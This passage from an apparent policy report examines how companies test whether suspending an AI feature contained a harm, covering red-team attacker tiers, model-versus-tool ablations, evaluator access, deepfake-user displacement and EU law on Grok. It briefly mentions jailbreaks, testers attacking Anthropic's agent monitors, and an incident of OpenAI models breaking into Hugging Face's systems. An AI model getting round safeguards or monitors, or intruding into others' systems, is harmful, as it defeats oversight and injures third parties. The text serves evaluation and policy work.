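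Filtering is even slower because the developer has to retrain the model from scratch. Filtering the data for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors. For a frontier company, the retraining would probably take months and repeat the most expensive part of building the model.

GRAM is the exception, since switching off a module is as quick as switching off a browser. But the company has to decide before pretraining which subjects get a module. It could plan one for virology, which developers have worried about for years. It would be much less likely to plan one for the link between a person's face and voice, which ByteDance had to deal with two days after opening Seedance 2.0 to the public.

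## How can one test whether a suspension contained the hazard?

A company that discovers a harm usually disables a feature first, because that is faster than retraining the model. To find out whether that was enough, it has to check whether anyone can still cause the harm. An error message where the feature used to be isn't sufficient evidence, because people may be able to cause the same harm by other means.

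In an invented example, a company learns that people are using its assistant to find out where strangers live, so it switches off the assistant's web search.

### From the harm to the test

The company first needs to say exactly what it wants to prevent. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes a risk by naming a threat actor, a way of doing harm and a target. Here, the actor might be a jealous former partner with no technical skill, the method an assistant that turns a name and some photographs into an address, and the target a private individual. With a vaguer aim, such as "the assistant must not look people up", the company would count the suspension as a success even if the model could still recognise a street from a photograph.

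Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the scenarios that demand the least skill from the AI system. If it can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones.

The company then lists every route to the model, as in the inventory for Gemma 3, and every tool on each route that could replace search. Testers try to cause the harm through each route. They can't ethically track down unsuspecting strangers, so they need a proxy task, a safe exercise that requires the same abilities, such as looking for the homes of volunteers.

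The testers also have to try hard enough. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests for misuse work only if the testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. How much effort this takes depends on what the attacker can change.

| Who might cause the harm | What they can change | What testers should try |
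|---|---|---|
| A casual user of the app | The wording of the request | Ordinary requests, rephrased a few times |
| A persistent user with several accounts | The wording, the route and any pasted material | Known jailbreaks on every app and website, with search results pasted in by hand |
| A programmer with an API account | The system prompt and the tools as well | New instructions, a replacement search tool, and fine-tuning if the company sells it |
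| Someone with a copy of the weights | Everything | All of the above, with no filters and with further training |

Testers need a baseline from the same tasks with search still on. Without it, a success rate of 5% after the suspension could mean that the suspension worked or that the tasks were always too hard.

It also helps to know what people can do without the assistant. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes simulations in which novices attempt part of an attack with or without a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has made such a comparison. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet.

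For a suspension, testers could add another group, which uses the product with the feature switched off. Suppose people find 60% of the volunteers' homes with the full assistant, 25% with the restricted one and 20% with an ordinary search engine. Then

share of the added risk removed = (60 − 25) / (60 − 20) = 0.88

The restricted assistant still helps a little, but most of the remaining 25% has nothing to do with it.

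The company also has to keep checking after the change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. It recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds. In the example, the condition might be that search is off on every route and no other tool can open web pages. If another team then adds a tool that reads web links, the company has to test again.

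While monitoring the suspension, the company should add up harmful requests across all routes to the model. If they fall from 1,000 to 50 a day in the app but rise from 100 to 400 through the API, the total has fallen by 59%, compared with 95% in the app alone. The company receives no records from downloaded copies, so the true total may be higher.

### Varying the model and the tool separately

If the success rate falls after a suspension, the company still doesn't know how much of the hazard came from the tool and how much from the model. Testers can find out by running the same task in four set-ups, using the current model and a weaker one, each with and without the tool. The table gives invented results for four versions of the address task.

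| What the user supplies | Current model with search | Current model without search | Weaker model with search | Weaker model without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full name and a town | 60% | 5% | 50% | 3% |
| The view from a bedroom window | 60% | 55% | 10% | 8% |
| A photograph with part of a shop sign | 60% | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| A name that appeared in old news reports | 60% | 55% | 50% | 5% |

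When a model is given a person's name and town and asked for their address, the hazard comes from the search tool. The address is in an online directory, where even the weaker model can find it. Switching off search therefore prevents nearly all of the harm, while replacing the model would barely help.

In the window-view example, the hazard lies in the model, which learned in training what many places look like. Switching off search lowers the success rate only from 60% to 55%. To contain the hazard, the company would have to stop the model from answering such questions or withdraw the model.

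The shop sign example requires both a model that can identify the chain from the sign and a search tool that can find its branches. Removing either prevents most of the harm, so the company can remove whichever its users will miss less. But the hazard will return if a later product supplies the missing part, for example if the company upgrades the weaker model and leaves search on.

Either the current model or search is enough to supply the name in old news reports, so the company has to deal with both. The current model has memorized the reports, and the weaker model can look them up. Switching off search alone would leave 55%, and replacing the model while keeping search would still leave 50%. A tester who tried only the first change might wrongly conclude that the problem was all in the model.

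A single number distinguishes these last two cases from the others:

interaction = (gain from search with the current model) − (gain from search with the weaker model)

For the shop sign, the interaction is (60 − 5) − (10 − 2) = 47 points. A large positive interaction means that the harm requires both parts. For the old news reports, it is (60 − 55) − (50 − 5) = −40 points, and a large negative interaction means that either part alone is enough to cause the harm. When the interaction is small, as in the first two versions (8 and 3 points), the larger drop shows which part contains the hazard.

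A sensible weaker model is one that people could switch to, such as the best model they can download for free. The "weaker model with search" column then shows what would remain possible if the company withdrew its own model altogether. Testers should also count refusals separately, since a weaker model might score 10% only because its developer trained it to refuse more often.

Detecting a small difference takes many attempts. With 100 attempts in each set-up, the sampling error on the difference between 60% and 55% is about 14 percentage points either way, so the test could not show whether search mattered for the window view. Reducing the error to 5 points would take about 750 attempts in each set-up.

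Researchers have run experiments of this type, though on ordinary tasks and with changes to more than one tool. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work as an agent. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if attempts affected by a software bug count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 6 points. A company therefore can't assume that removing a piece of software will affect its next model as it affected the last one.

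Starace's experiment also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. The simplest scaffold had a full browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the 28 points may have come from the difference in tools.

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on imitation versions of Gmail, Slack and three other office services. The researchers switched two parts of the set-up on and off: instructions for using each service, and a general prompt that included safety rules. To save money, they ran all four combinations for only five of their eleven pairings of a model with agent software. For five others, they ran only "both off" and "both on", so those results can't show which part caused any difference.

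Their scoring method would suit a test of a suspension. They compared the services' databases before and after each run to check whether an agent had actually forwarded a confidential file, regardless of what it reported. They also scored harmful actions separately from success. On one agent framework, the top five models completed between 53% and 63% of the ordinary tasks, but their rates of unsafe action ranged from 7% to 23%, with no consistent relation between the two. Testers therefore need to measure the harm directly, because a general score doesn't reliably predict it.

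### What 300 failures can show

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts after the suspension and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.00994. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 1%, which matches the 3/*n* shortcut used earlier for OpenAI's voice classifier. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 failures can't rule out a rate of about 1%.

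If people make a million attempts a day on a popular product, an upper bound of 1% on the success rate still allows up to 10,000 successes a day. To lower that to ten a day, the testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a success. A low rate also gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. At 1%, a person who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

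Attempts in a real test are rarely independent. If testers write 30 prompts and run each ten times, and each prompt either always works or never does, the 300 runs count as only 30 independent attempts. The upper bound is then about 10%.

The bound also applies only to attempts like those the testers made. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify that an AI system is safe, notes that a product typically receives many more inputs in use than in testing. It compares this to a brake cable that never snaps in the manufacturer's tests but eventually snaps in one of the many cars sold. The comparison may understate the risk for AI products, because people search for inputs that work and share them. One working prompt posted on a forum could quickly raise the success rate from almost zero to nearly 100%.

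### Getting the best out of the model

Testers may also miss a capability because they set the model up badly or stop it too soon. Evaluators call this under-elicitation. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reported how much the result can depend on how many tokens testers let an agent use.

The Institute measured each model's time horizon on computer security tasks, here meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. On a simulated network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to attack, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped at 2.5 million would have found no successes and might have wrongly reported that the models couldn't attack the network.

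The Institute therefore recommends testing at several budgets and plotting the results. If the success rate is still rising when the testers stop, they have found only a minimum. On a test of health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget, so extra tokens don't always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also recommends reporting capability as a function of computing power and stating the rules of the test. For a suspension, the rules would include which tools remained on and how many retries the testers allowed.

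Better software around the model, called a scaffold, can matter even more. Barnett and Thiergart recount that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw, in a security benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

Like Sharkey and colleagues, Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't set an upper limit on what a model can do. That seems right about the model, but a company that has suspended a feature needs only a bound on what likely attackers can get out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle provide this if the testers got more out of the model than the attackers could, although they doubted in 2024 that existing tests did.

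### Arguing that a model is unable to cause the harm

Companies sometimes have to justify keeping a model available, and the argument they need depends on the test results. Goemans and colleagues distinguish an inability argument, that "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards", from a control argument, which is only that the system can't do X given the existing safeguards.

*Safety Cases* sets a high standard for inability. The claim has to hold even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. The developer has to show that:

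- its testers have identified the ways in which people or the AI system itself could cause the harm, about as well as real attackers would;
- a model that fails the proxy tasks could not cause the harm in any of those ways;
- the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on examples of how to do them;
- fine-tuning reliably brings out such abilities when they exist;
- the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, even as people modify it or it learns.

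A disabled feature can't support this argument, because the developer must set aside such restrictions to make it. Suppose the company in the example switches off search and reports that its assistant then found no addresses. To argue that the assistant is unable to find them, the company would have to let the testers connect another search tool. Given a full name and a town, the assistant would then presumably succeed about 60% of the time again.

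The company could still make a control argument. *Safety Cases* requires such an argument to show that the weights are secure and that users can't get round the restrictions. Even a control argument would apparently have failed for OpenAI's 2023 suspension of browsing, because plugins gave users a way round the restriction.

*Safety Cases* also recommends using easier versions of the task to measure a margin of safety. A model that can't name the country where a photograph was taken is much further from locating a specific house than one that regularly identifies the right town. Without a margin, a new scaffold could make the model dangerous soon after the tests. The data-filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* came closer to meeting the inability standard than any model with a merely disabled feature could.

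*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) noted that developers argued mainly that their systems lacked the ability to cause catastrophic harm. *Safety Cases* expected such arguments to fail as models improved, because an AI system able to do half of all valuable mental work would probably also have some dangerous abilities. For many suspended features, developers could never plausibly claim that the model lacked the ability. xAI sells image editing and ByteDance sells lifelike video, so both need to show that their controls work.

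### The access outside testers need

Outsiders can test a public product without permission, as reporters did when they retested Grok's image editing. With an API account, they can also run much of the four-way comparison, because they can choose the model and connect their own search tool. But because of refusals and filters, they often can't tell whether the model is unable to do something or just declines.

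For a full test, testers would need a version of the model without refusal training, the option to fine-tune it, and a large token budget. They would also need the feature as it was before the suspension, a list of every product and reseller that uses the model, and records of use before and after the suspension. They would need the right to publish an unfavourable result.

Developers give outside evaluators some of this access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators have tested models through an API, though some have received versions with fewer safeguards or models that the company used only internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning text for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

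In 2026 evaluators also began working inside the companies. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved, so they could not rerun the incident with one thing changed, which the four-way comparison requires.

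Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the company's pilot programme much more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI under that programme for four months, with limits on what they can see.

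Transluce, another nonprofit, describes its terms of access in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff were to have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. A similar clause could stop testers from publishing what they learned about a model that a company had withdrawn from the public but still used itself.

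Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests OpenAI declined. This is in line with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for independence, full editorial control and openness about evaluators' access. If the testers find nothing, readers can then at least tell whether the company limited their search.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists alignment, safeguards and monitoring as the subjects of its pilots. A check on a suspended feature would fit under safeguards, but the testers would also have to try the resellers, wrappers and downloaded copies, which they can't do with access only to OpenAI's systems.

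## Is closing only some routes still worth doing?

Testers who check every route to a suspended capability will often find one still open, as reporters did with Grok's image editing. Closing only some routes reduces exposure to the hazard but does not contain it. How much this helps depends largely on how many people switch to the remaining routes.

### Casual and determined users

Supporters of partial closure can argue that most misuse is casual and stops when it takes more effort.

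Requests to Grok give this some support. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study of tools that undress people in photographs, found over 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026. Most were posted between the end of December and 11 January. People posted about 33,000 in February, when Grok appeared to have stopped complying, and about 15,000 in March. The drop doesn't show how many people gave up, because some may have moved to another tool and press attention was also fading. The March requests also suggest that refusals didn't deter everyone.

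Determined users may not need another route. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and an attacker with 50 attempts would get through 97% of the time. Closing a route can still do a lot of good if these people cause only a small part of the harm, but for some hazards they cause nearly all of it.

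Closing a route also gives a company time to make a slower repair to the model itself. That time is limited if other developers are catching up. The same update puts open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so people may soon be able to download a model with the capability a company has just restricted.

Critics may worry that a company will lose interest in a deeper repair once press coverage fades. The record is mixed. OpenAI restored browsing with a way for publishers to opt out, and Google brought back Gemini's pictures of people with a newer image model, but xAI was promoting a new photo editor while people could still get sexualised pictures from Grok. Nobody can tell from these cases whether a full shutdown would have led to faster or better repairs. When a company suspends a feature, it could address this worry by announcing what tests the feature must pass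 before it returns.

Paid or verified access makes the remaining users easier to identify. It also makes misuse easier to spot afterwards, since an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each request alone. But it gives people who want to avoid detection a reason to leave, and other services may ask for very little identification or money. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 163 undressing sites that people in Britain could open, and only two verified that users were adults. Some charged as little as a dollar a picture, and some routed card payments through cryptocurrency firms, which makes it harder for payment companies to cut them off.

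Partial closure also lets harmless uses continue. If xAI had shut down image editing altogether, people could not have used it to remove a lamp post from a holiday photo. But people can still abuse an editor that stays open, unless the company can tell abusive edits from harmless ones.

The public may also think that a company has solved a problem when it has only closed the most visible route. Someone who read X's announcement in January might reasonably have assumed that Grok could no longer undress her in photos. There seems to be no study of how often people make this mistake. Companies could address it by listing the routes they have left open. Google did something like this when it removed Gemma from AI Studio and said that developers could still use it through the API.

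### Estimating the effect on total harm

Let *s* be the share of the harmful output that came through the closed route, and *m* the share of that output that moves elsewhere. Then

fall in the total = *s* × (1 − *m*)

If the closed route produced 80% of harmful pictures and 40% of those move to other routes, the total falls by 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. For every 100 pictures made before the closure, 20 were already made elsewhere and 32 move, which leaves 52.

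This treats all pictures as equally harmful. If a picture that moves does *k* times as much harm as before, the fall in total harm is

*s* × (1 − *k* × *m*)

If the pictures that move mostly stay private, *k* is probably below 1. At *k* = 0.5, total harm falls by 64%. But if people move to a site that ignores takedown requests, *k* could be above 1. The closure leaves total harm unchanged at *k* = 2.5 and increases it at higher values.

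The calculation is different for a harm that needs only one success, such as the release of a dangerous virus. What matters then is the chance that anyone succeeds. If successes are independent and people would cause λ of them on average, the chance of at least one is

1 − *e*^(−λ)

The table compares a 48% fall in λ with the 4% fall that the first formula gives if 95% of the attempts move elsewhere.

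| Expected successes with no closure | Chance of at least one | After a 48% fall | After a 4% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 5.1% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 63% | 41% | 62% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

A 48% fall in expected successes cuts the risk of a disaster almost in half if one was unlikely to begin with, but makes almost no difference to the risk if many people could already succeed. The last column is probably more realistic for such harms, because anyone prepared to build a weapon is unlikely to give up when an app stops helping.

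### Where people went when other services closed

The 40% figure is only an illustration, and no AI company seems to have published what its users did after a suspension. The closest evidence comes from websites that closed or changed their rules.

MrDeepfakes, a site for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider dropped it. In November 2023 it had 43,000 videos of about 3,800 people, and viewers had watched them more than 1.5 billion times, according to research quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The site had benefited from an earlier closure. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) notes that it opened in February 2018, eight days after Reddit removed its deepfakes community.

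Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for the displaced activity on three other sites, two of which they do not name. To estimate how many deepfakes people would have posted there if MrDeepfakes had stayed open, they used a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake section, they combined the site's other pornographic sections into a weighted average that had followed the same trend before the closure. They treated any later gap between the deepfake section and this average as the effect of the closure. To judge whether a gap could be chance, they repeated the calculation for ordinary sections and checked whether the deepfake section stood out most.

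| Section | Posts per week compared with the forecast | Rank of the change among the sections compared |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more | 1st of 10 |
| Site A, deepfakes | 737 more | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated | 103 more | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, fakes | 17 more | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, celebrities | 65 fewer | 8th of 48 |

The first three changes stand out, but the last two could easily be due to chance. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86% asked for fake explicit images, and most targets seemed to be private individuals such as girlfriends and classmates. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved rather than shrank.

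This is good evidence that the closure did not suppress posting across the three sites, but much weaker evidence of displacement. A week before the closure, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing such images, and the study can't separate the effects of the two events. Posting on Site A began to rise in mid-March, before either. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in its lifetime, or about 130 a week over seven years, though probably more towards the end. The increase on Site A was more than five times that weekly average, so even if every contributor to MrDeepfakes had moved there, much of the growth would need another explanation, such as better tools. The study counted posts rather than viewers, so the closure may still have reduced the number of people who watched deepfakes.

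Users who move may stay together. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) examines the 2022 effort by internet companies to cut off Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment. Activity shifted to the forum's own channels on the messaging app Telegram and did not change significantly at a rival forum. A company looking for displaced users should probably start where their old community is sending them.

Undressing sites have also survived a good deal of enforcement. In June 2025, the San Francisco City Attorney announced the closure of 10 sites and a $100,000 penalty for one operator (*City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, ten of the leading sites together received over 10 million visits that October, 4% more than six months earlier, and one had more than doubled its usual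 traffic. Because these sites had survived, their growth doesn't show that total traffic rose, but it does suggest that people had little trouble finding a replacement. The closures may also not apply everywhere, since the City Attorney later told Indicator that 11 sites had closed, "at least in California".

Closing a service that many sites depend on could have a larger effect. Lakatos examined 85 undressing sites in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and found signs that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62 of them. About 47% of visits to the ten most popular sites came through search results, links, advertisements or social media, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, and other companies could restrict those routes. The rest were direct visits, mostly by people who presumably already knew the address.

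App stores are one such route. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found undressing apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer found them in June. In October, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 such apps. The two groups may have searched differently, so the apps had not necessarily come back. When the stores removed an app, it still worked on the test phones, so removal stopped only new downloads.

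Civitai is a site where people share image models, including small add-ons called LoRA adapters that can teach a general model to draw a particular person from a few photographs. It tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025. For *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) later collected 23,947 models from eight sites, all advertised for uses that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. Of the collected models created in April 2025, 62% were on an archive site with no published content policy, and 79% of those had arrived from Civitai on 24 April, the day after the change.

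This looks more like bulk copying than thousands of people changing sites. About half of the month's new entries appeared in one place on one day, while the number of new models on Civitai hardly changed (451 in April and 446 in May). Copying still weakened Civitai's rules, because the archive kept 997 models available that Civitai had removed. Wang and colleagues do not report how many models Civitai removed in total, so the proportion that remained available is unknown. Their collection also covers many kinds of content, and only 935 of the models were for imitating real people.

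Civitai banned models of real people outright in 2025. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) mentions an investigation that found about 5,000 of them had moved to Hugging Face. Researchers had earlier counted nearly 35,000 such models on public sites, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. These counts give only an uncertain estimate of *m*. Dividing the first by the second gives 14%, which would be encouragingly low, but the counts may not cover the same models, and others may have gone to different sites or stayed on people's computers. The 5,000 may also have been the most popular ones. Anyone with a few photographs can train a replacement, so a count of surviving models is a poor guide to how many pictures people make.

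None of these studies gives a reliable value of *m* for an AI product. The people they studied had mostly sought out a specialised site, whereas many Grok users only had to reply to a post they were already reading, so a smaller share of them would probably move.

### Is safety a property of the model?

People who disagree about partial closure often disagree about a more basic question, whether a model can be safe or dangerous apart from its use. In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, it can't. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails a link to a malicious page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The model that writes it has no access to the page, so it could refuse reliably only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor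 would put most defences where attackers use the output, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked links.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) develops the same idea for AI products. It argues that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it, so filters that judge only the text will block some honest users and let some attackers through. It proposes checking hard-to-fake facts about users, such as where they work. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, observe that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather, while people working on frontier AI typically assess the model apart from any specific application.

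On this view, restricting access and monitoring accounts are the main defence, and a company can justifiably leave the model unchanged. But both measures require someone to control access, and a developer can't suspend the account or verify the employer of someone running a downloaded model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that once a developer releases a model's weights, the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly", and that safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

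Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They make exceptions for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They also judge that open models substantially increase the risk from intimate images made without consent, but add little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. Their judgement about software flaws needs revisiting, since models tested in 2026 could complete computer security tasks that take a person hours.

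Their argument about biological weapons has also become less convincing. They wrote that the information is readily available online and that the hard steps are obtaining materials and working in a laboratory. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, non-experts had much better odds of writing a feasible virus protocol with frontier models than with the internet alone. Turning a protocol into a weapon still takes difficult laboratory work, but the models evidently provide help that a search engine doesn't.

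The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest. One reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor are among the many contributors to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, that report finds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, but also that society's resilience plays a critical role.

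The argument from context is most persuasive when the same output can be innocent or harmful. For example, a picture of someone in a bikini does not show whether the person consented to it, though a company can still have its model refuse all nudity. Each of these harms also tends to affect a different person, so a closure that prevents half of them spares half the victims.

The case for securing the weights is strongest when the output is dangerous in almost anyone's hands and one success could be catastrophic. For detailed help with a pathogen, the relevant row of the table may be the one where 95% of attempts move to another route and the risk falls from 63% to 62%. The developer should still close the app that day, because that is quick and may stop an impulsive user. But a larger reduction would require keeping the knowledge out of any weights it publishes and protecting its unpublished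 weights from theft.

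## Do laws and regulators act against the feature, the system or the model?

A government order to change or withdraw an AI product can apply to one feature, the whole service or the underlying model. The authorities that dealt with Grok's images in 2026 acted mostly against the service. American regulators have sometimes made companies delete models, but usually because of how the companies got their data rather than what the models could do.

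### Systems and models in EU law

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. Under the definitions reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many systems.

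Recital 97, an explanatory note in the AI Act (included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), distinguishes models from systems in much the same way as the *International AI Safety Report*. Under the recital, a model is only a component, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The European Commission therefore expects most AI agents to count as systems. In Grok's case, the weights are the model, and the app, the website and the chatbot inside X are systems.

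Article 3 defines two ways of removing a system. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that organisations already have. For a chatbot on a company's own servers, switching off the servers does both. The two differ for software that people download. Microsoft removed VibeVoice's code from its public repository, which resembled a withdrawal and did not affect the copies people already had.

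According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may also request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The Act lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply. Article 3 defines recall only for systems, so it is unclear what recalling a model involves. Recalling GPT-4o would presumably have meant closing every route to it through OpenAI and Microsoft, but recalling Gemma 3 could hardly mean getting back every copy.

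The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed parts of it, but the law firm Cooley notes that enforcement powers kept their original starting date of 2 August 2026. By December, the position was as follows:

| Target | Who can act | What they can do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The Commission | Request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | In force |
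| Systems whose maker also made the model, and systems built into very large platforms | The AI Office, which is part of the Commission | Inspect, order changes, impose fines, and withdraw or recall the system | In force, with some exceptions by sector |
| Systems that make sexual images of people without consent | The AI Office or national authorities | Enforce an outright ban | In force since 2 December |
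| "High-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring | Mostly national authorities | Restrict, withdraw or recall systems that break the rules | Main obligations postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

Grok seems to fall under the AI Office's authority on two grounds, because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot and because X is a very large platform.

### How the EU worded its ban on undressing tools

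One of the July amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers sexual abuse material involving children.

A company breaks the ban if it offers a system intended for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if it lacks adequate safeguards and such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification. The second rule covers ordinary image editors like Grok's.

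The legislators wrote that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. Two of their example safeguards, cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, affect the weights. The others, such as filters, usage restrictions and systems for detecting abuse, leave the weights unchanged. A company can choose among these safeguards, so it can keep the capability if it contains the hazard.

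The amendments set no maximum failure rate. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. A comparison with competitors could settle some cases. In Reuters' tests in January, Grok produced most of the sexualised images that reporters requested, while three rival chatbots refused every time. If reporters got the same result with requests for nudity today, xAI would struggle to argue that its safeguards were state of the art. xAI also has to correct misuse that others report, so it can't rely on a good pre-launch test result.

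The new ban on intimate images excludes partly nude pictures in which the intimate parts are not revealed. Grok typically refused full nudity but put people into bikinis and underwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced roughly three million sexualised images. Most of them would probably have fallen outside the ban, though other laws may cover them. The ban would have covered the more explicit pictures from Grok's website.

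An intimate image that would otherwise be unlawful is lawful if the person shown consents to it. A company that offers a tool for making such images has to be able to collect and demonstrate that consent, which would require something like ByteDance's liveness check.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, however, the limit is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out. An independent undressing site that takes in €2 million a year could face a fine of at most

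0.07 × €2,000,000 = €140,000

The fine may not deter a profitable site, so an order to stop operating could matter more. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. That is too soon to show much about how well enforcement will work. The Commission's consultation on draft guidelines was also still open, and was due to run until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

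### What the authorities asked of X and xAI

When Grok's pictures spread in January 2026, this ban did not exist, so authorities used laws on online platforms, personal data and unlawful conduct.

The European Commission first ordered X to preserve documents about Grok. On 26 January it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation covered Grok's functions within X, but not its separate app and website. To comply, X would have to show that it had properly assessed the risks of those functions and taken effective measures against them.

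Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok, and that one described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle found that X and xAI offered Grok in three variants, and argues that X should have assessed it because it was either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. If X could leave Grok out, a platform could avoid scrutiny of a risky feature by calling it a separate product. This has mattered more since July, because the amended AI Act makes these risk assessments the starting point for examining AI systems built into large platforms. In December, Vergnolle was still awaiting the outcome of the investigation.

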